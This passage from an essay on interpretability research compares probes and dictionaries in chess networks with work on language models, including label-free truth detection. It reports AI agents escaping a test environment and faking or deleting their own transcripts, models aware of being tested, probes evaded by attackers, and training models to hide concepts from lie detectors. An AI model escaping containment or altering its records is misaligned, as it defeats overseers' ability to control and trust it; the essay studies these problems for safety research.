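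The example confirms that a word can reliably affect a model in a way people wouldn't guess. But it is far from a concept that people lack, since everyone knows what a short answer is. To name something new, researchers would first have to find it, perhaps by training a word on the difference between answers the model prefers and ones it rejects. Schut and colleagues did something similar with AlphaZero's lines of play. So far, the model can take the new words as input but can't produce them. People would also have to learn the word. The grandmaster study comes closest to testing this, but it had no control group.

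### Going beyond human labels

Almost every label so far has come from people or from models that people trained. If a model can work out things that nobody else can, nobody will be able to label them. Collin Burns, who has studied how to find truth inside language models, has argued that methods that don't need labels should still work then.

His idea relies on logic. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a direction in activation space that represents truth should give them opposite scores. If p is a score between 0 and 1, then

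p(statement) + p(negation) = 1

In 2022 Burns and colleagues found directions in a language model that correlated with truth, without using any labels. Their method looks for a direction along which the scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1. A direction that always gave 0.5 would also satisfy this condition, so the method rewards confident scores too. No one needs to know the correct answers to use it.

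The method's weakness is that directions for things other than truth can satisfy the same equation. If most people believe a statement, they reject its negation, so a direction for popular opinion would pass the test too. It would differ from the direction for truth only where the model represents the right answer and most people are wrong, and those are the cases where the method would be needed.

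Chess can be used to test which of the two a method has picked up. Endgame databases contain the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, including many that grandmasters misjudge. For these misjudged positions, researchers could give a general model the statement "White wins this position" and its negation, and check whether the direction found without labels matches the database or the grandmasters. The model would have to be good enough at endgames to judge some of these positions correctly.

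### The dispute over narrow testbeds

A general AI model can have information about the people who study it and something to gain from misleading them, while AlphaZero has neither. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested influenced his team's change of direction. In a July 2026 security incident, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment. Henry cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the agents had looked for ways to fake or delete their own transcripts. The agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

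Chess networks are still worth practising on because a method has to work on a system that isn't resisting before it can work on one that is. A chess network can do no damage while researchers experiment on it, it has knowledge that people may lack, and the rules or a deep search can expose most wrong answers. A dictionary that misses part of the board when nothing is hiding it is unlikely to do better against concealment. Resistance may also be harder inside a network than in its behaviour, because an agent can edit a transcript but a network needs its activations to do its work. Henry argues that a model that behaves differently when watched defeats testing, but doesn't obviously defeat a reading of what it computes.

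Against this, success on a network that can't resist is no evidence about one that can, because the test leaves out the difficulty. Practising on cooperative systems could even lead researchers to the wrong tools. A network can store the same information in many ways, and training that rewards undetected lies may favour the ways that a probe misses. Attackers got past Gemini's probes by adapting their prompts, which suggests what such pressure can do, even when it comes from users and not from the model. Practice also takes time that researchers could now spend on general models worth worrying about, which nobody had in 2017.

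The objection is right about successes, but failures carry over better and are the more useful result of the chess work. They include probes that measured something correlated with a concept instead of the concept itself, features with misleading labels, and a Go program that seems to detect loops but still loses to them. These failures occurred in models that weren't resisting inspection, so there is no reason to expect them to disappear in models that do. A failure in chess still doesn't rule a method out, because some newer methods need a model that can write, which chess engines can't do.

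Researchers could also train a chess network to make a probe for mate threats fail while keeping its playing strength. The rules would still determine where the threats are, and puzzles would show whether the network still responded to them, so researchers could tell whether training had hidden the concept or destroyed it. A second team could then try to recover the concept with other tools. Cooney and colleagues call for a similar experiment with language models, in which researchers train them directly against lie detectors. Neither experiment would reproduce a model that works out for itself that someone is reading its activations.

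### Method by method

| Method | What chess established | What researchers have shown on general models | What is untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probes for defined concepts | Many human concepts are readable in a self-taught network and not in a random one | Probes detect misuse and prompted lies well; results on trained liars conflict | Capable models with hidden goals that nobody gave them |
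| Tracing concepts through training | Material matters early, and the timing is similar across runs with the same settings | Lie detectors tend to work better on more capable models, which compares finished models only | Whether probes could date the start of deception before it shows in behaviour |
| Intervening on activations | Small pushes improve puzzle play, but concepts are entangled | Role-play directions change how often a model discloses a hidden fact | Whether removing a "deception" direction stops deception or only its usual wording |
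| Sparse dictionaries | Features are clearer than single neurons, but explain only part of a decision | They help to describe models; two leading teams no longer aim to explain whole networks | Whether they contain the features that matter most for safety |
| Finding concepts without labels | AlphaZero's search can supply the contrasts; whether the results are new to people is uncertain | Some directions track truth or knowledge, and written descriptions reveal unspoken awareness of tests | Whether these methods follow the truth where people are wrong |
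| Teaching or naming new concepts | Four grandmasters improved, without a control group | A new word can change a model's answers, and the model can explain it in its own terms | Whether people can learn an idea from a general model that they did not already have |
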